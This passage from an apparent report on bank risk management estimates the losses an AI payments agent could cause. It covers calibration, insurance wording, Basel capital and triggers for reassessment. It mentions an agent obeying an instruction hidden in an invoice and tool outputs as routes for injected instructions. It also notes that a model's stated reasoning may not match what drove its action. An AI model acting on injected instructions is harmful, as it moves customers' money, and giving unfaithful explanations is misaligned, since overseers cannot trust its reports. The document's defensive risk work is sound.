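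The bank can estimate frequency from its tests, incident records and the industry counts described earlier. To estimate losses, it can start with what the agent can do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests recording the highest value and speed of an agent's transactions, and the time staff need to detect, stop and reverse a mistake. If the agent can send at most €600,000 an hour across all accounts and staff usually stop it within two hours, a thief gets €1.2 million. Investigation, repairs and lost work might add €0.8 million, for a total of €2 million. In a bad case, the theft runs for 20 hours over a weekend and costs €12 million, and fines, compensation and legal fees add another €28 million.

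Experts have to fill the gaps with estimates, and they are often too sure of themselves. To check for this, the bank asks each expert for 90% ranges on questions whose answers it already knows, such as how many staff clicked on a fake phishing email last year. About nine in ten of the ranges should contain the true answer. A perfectly calibrated expert would capture five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 tests, so one who scores five is almost certainly overconfident.

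The bank can correct for this by treating that expert's "90%" ranges as 50% ranges. On a bell curve, a 90% range is 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range, so on a logarithmic scale an estimate of €1 million to €4 million would widen to roughly €0.4 million to €11 million. The bank can also check the expert's confidence by offering a choice between two imaginary bets with the same prize. One pays if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays if the expert draws a winning ball from a bag in which nine out of ten balls win. An expert who prefers the bag is less than 90% sure of the range.

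Good scores on such questions don't show that the expert knows how often rare attacks succeed. Nobody can check an estimate of "once in 50 years" against a few years of results.

FAIR also treats the number of attempts and their chance of success as separate inputs, but both would rise if a working attack began circulating among criminals.

### Which input drives the answer

| What varies | Yearly chance of losing over €10 million | Over €100 million |
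|---|---|---|
| Nothing (central estimate) | 0.38% | 0.03% |
| Frequency, from 0.5% to 5% | 0.09% to 0.94% | 0.008% to 0.08% |
| Median loss, from €1 million to €4 million | 0.30% to 0.51% | 0.04% to 0.02% |
| 95th percentile, from €20 million to €80 million | 0.25% to 0.47% | 0.005% to 0.08% |

For losses over €10 million, frequency matters by far the most. Nearly all of the 2% comes from events that defeat every safeguard at once, so the bank would learn more from investigating shared credentials and weaknesses than from refining its loss figures.

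For losses over €100 million, the 95th percentile matters at least as much. A fourfold change in it changes the answer about sixteenfold. Raising the median while the 95th percentile stays fixed narrows the curve, which lowers the chance of an extreme loss. The lognormal curve also has no upper limit, but the agent can't send more than its hourly cap allows. An assessor should ask what would have to happen for the bank to lose €100 million, and drop that part of the curve if nobody can describe a way it could happen.

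### Accepting, reducing or withdrawing

Suppose the board has set a limit of 0.5% on the yearly chance of losing over €10 million through the agent. The central estimate of 0.38% is below the limit, but the top of the range, 0.94%, is well above it. If the range of frequencies has a 90% chance of containing the true frequency, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 23% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. A board that wants to be 95% sure that the risk is within the limit would have to refuse the agent as it stands. The board's tolerance should therefore include a confidence level as well as a limit, as a security claim does.

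| Choice | Yearly chance of losing over €10 million |
|---|---|
| Accept the agent as it is | 0.38% |
| Halve the agent's hourly cap | 0.31% |
| Halve the frequency of thefts | 0.19% |
| Insure the part of any loss between €5 million and €25 million | 0.14%, if the insurer always pays |

Halving the cap helps less than one might expect, because most of the cost of a very large theft comes from fines, compensation and legal fees. It is probably still worth doing, since it costs almost nothing.

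Withdrawing the agent removes its risk, but somebody still has to make the payments, and an employee can also fall for a false invoice. The bank should compare the agent's risk with that of whatever would replace it.

Whoever accepts the risk should sign a document that others can check later. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposes that the document specify the exact system and its limits, the evidence, the known weaknesses, the residual risk, the conditions of approval, the person who decided and the events that would reopen the decision. An American Banker opinion article on the US guidance suggests testing accountability by asking whether a bank can name the person responsible for each agent without making a phone call first.

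### What insurance covers

With the policy in the table above, the bank would pay the first €5 million of a loss and everything above €25 million. Its share would exceed €10 million only if the total loss exceeded €30 million. The insurer would expect to pay out about €61,000 a year and would charge more than that to cover its costs and uncertainty.

The benefit of insurance depends on the policy's wording. A one in four chance that the insurer could refuse the claim would raise the 0.14% figure to about 0.2%. American Banker reports that since 1 January 2026, Verisk's ISO, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These clauses have limited relevance to this bank because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage suffered by other people.

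A bank would claim for stolen money under its crime and cyber insurance policies, many of which were written with human thieves and employees in mind. A policy might cover payments that an outsider enters without permission, but set different terms, often with a much lower limit, for payments that an authorised employee was tricked into making. It may be unclear which terms apply when an AI agent with permission to make payments follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. The bank should ask its insurer about this exact case before relying on the cover.

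Some insurers sell policies designed for AI. For several years Munich Re has covered models that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for chatbot errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London. A policy for poor performance may not cover losses from a successful attack.

Suppliers are unlikely to cover the shortfall. According to American Banker, their contracts limit liability to 12 months of fees. If the bank pays €600,000 a year for its agent, the supplier would owe at most 1.5% of a €40 million loss.

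### The 99.9% in bank capital rules

Banks hold capital, which is money from shareholders, partly to absorb uninsured losses. The global Basel II rules, published in 2004, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold for operational risk. Operational risk is the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events such as fraud. The capital had to cover a year's operational losses with 99.9% confidence, meaning that losses would exceed it in only one year in 1,000.

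For the payments agent alone, that amount would be €40 million. A theft happens in 2% of years, and 5% of thefts cost more than €40 million, so a theft that large happens in 0.1% of years (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). If thefts happened in 0.5% of years, the bank would need about €9 million, and if they happened in 5% of years, about €84 million.

The 99.9% figure that may come up in discussions of security concerns the size of a bank's total losses in a year, not the number of successful attacks, so it doesn't show how likely a break-in is. For example, a bank that lost €1,000 to hackers every day would be certain to suffer an intrusion each year, but it would need less than €0.4 million to cover the year's losses.

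No bank had 1,000 years of records, so the models relied on other banks' losses and on experts' scenarios. The Basel Committee, which writes the global rules, eventually decided that the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare. Its final Basel III rules of December 2017 replaced them with one formula, which the EU has applied since January 2025:

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

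The business indicator measures a bank's size from its income and expenses over three years. The business indicator component is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part from €1 billion to €30 billion and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a component of €120 million plus €150 million, or €270 million.

The multiplier compares that component with 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over ten years. If this bank's average is €18 million, the two are equal and the multiplier is 1. A single €40 million theft would raise the average to €22 million, the multiplier to 1.06 and the required capital by about €17 million. The rules let each country fix the multiplier at 1. The EU has done this, so even a large theft would not change the requirement there.

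The formula does not account for how well a bank's models resist attack. Two banks with the same income and past losses need the same capital, even if one of them recently gave an agent control of its payments.

### What should reopen the decision

The FSB's final guidance on AI in finance, published on 15 October 2026, calls for banks to assess the risks of each use at the start "and thereafter", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), and notes that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB also dropped a line from its draft that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". That seems wise because, unlike an employee, an agent that passed last year's checks may now be running on a different language model.

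| Event | What the bank should redo |
|---|---|
| Staff retrain a model or rewrite an agent's instructions | Repeat the attack tests at the thresholds in use, and compare the results with the old version's |
| An agent gets a new tool or a higher limit | Recalculate the largest possible loss; test the tool's output and description as routes for injected instructions |
| Somebody publishes a new attack method | Try it on the whole system, with lower caps until the testers finish |
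| A supplier changes the model, its host or its own suppliers | Check the new version's origin; repeat the attack tests |
| An attack nearly succeeds | Find out which safeguards it passed, and revise the frequency |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's longer list of changes that call for reassessment includes new groups of customers, a larger scale and changes to monitoring. It considers a partial reassessment enough when the bank can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If a supplier updates the model every month and a full assessment takes six weeks, a bank that had to repeat the full assessment for every update would never have a current one. With partial reassessments, the bank could run a stored set of attacks on each new version within a day, and call in human testers twice a year or whenever the results get worse.

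The Cyber Risk Institute warns that AI now requires risk managers to decide faster than existing committees were designed to allow. If the risk committee meets every three months, an attack published the day after a meeting could keep working until the next one. The board can give one named person the authority to suspend the agent at once, and require the committee's approval only to restart it.

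Near misses deserve particular attention because they happen more often than thefts. Suppose a bank faces 1,000 attacks a year, and the agent and the fraud model each miss 1 in 100, independently. About one attack every ten years should then get past both and have to be stopped by the fixed rules. The chance of three or more such near misses in one year is about 1 in 6,500, so a bank that sees three has either been very unlucky or made a wrong assumption. Most likely, the agent and the fraud model share a weakness, or there were far more attacks than the bank assumed.

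To investigate, staff need records of what the agent read, which tools it called, what permissions it used and who approved each payment. The agent's explanation is less reliable, because a language model's stated reasoning may not match the steps that produced its action. The bank should treat the 2% figure as out of date and lower the agent's caps until staff know what the three attacks had in common.
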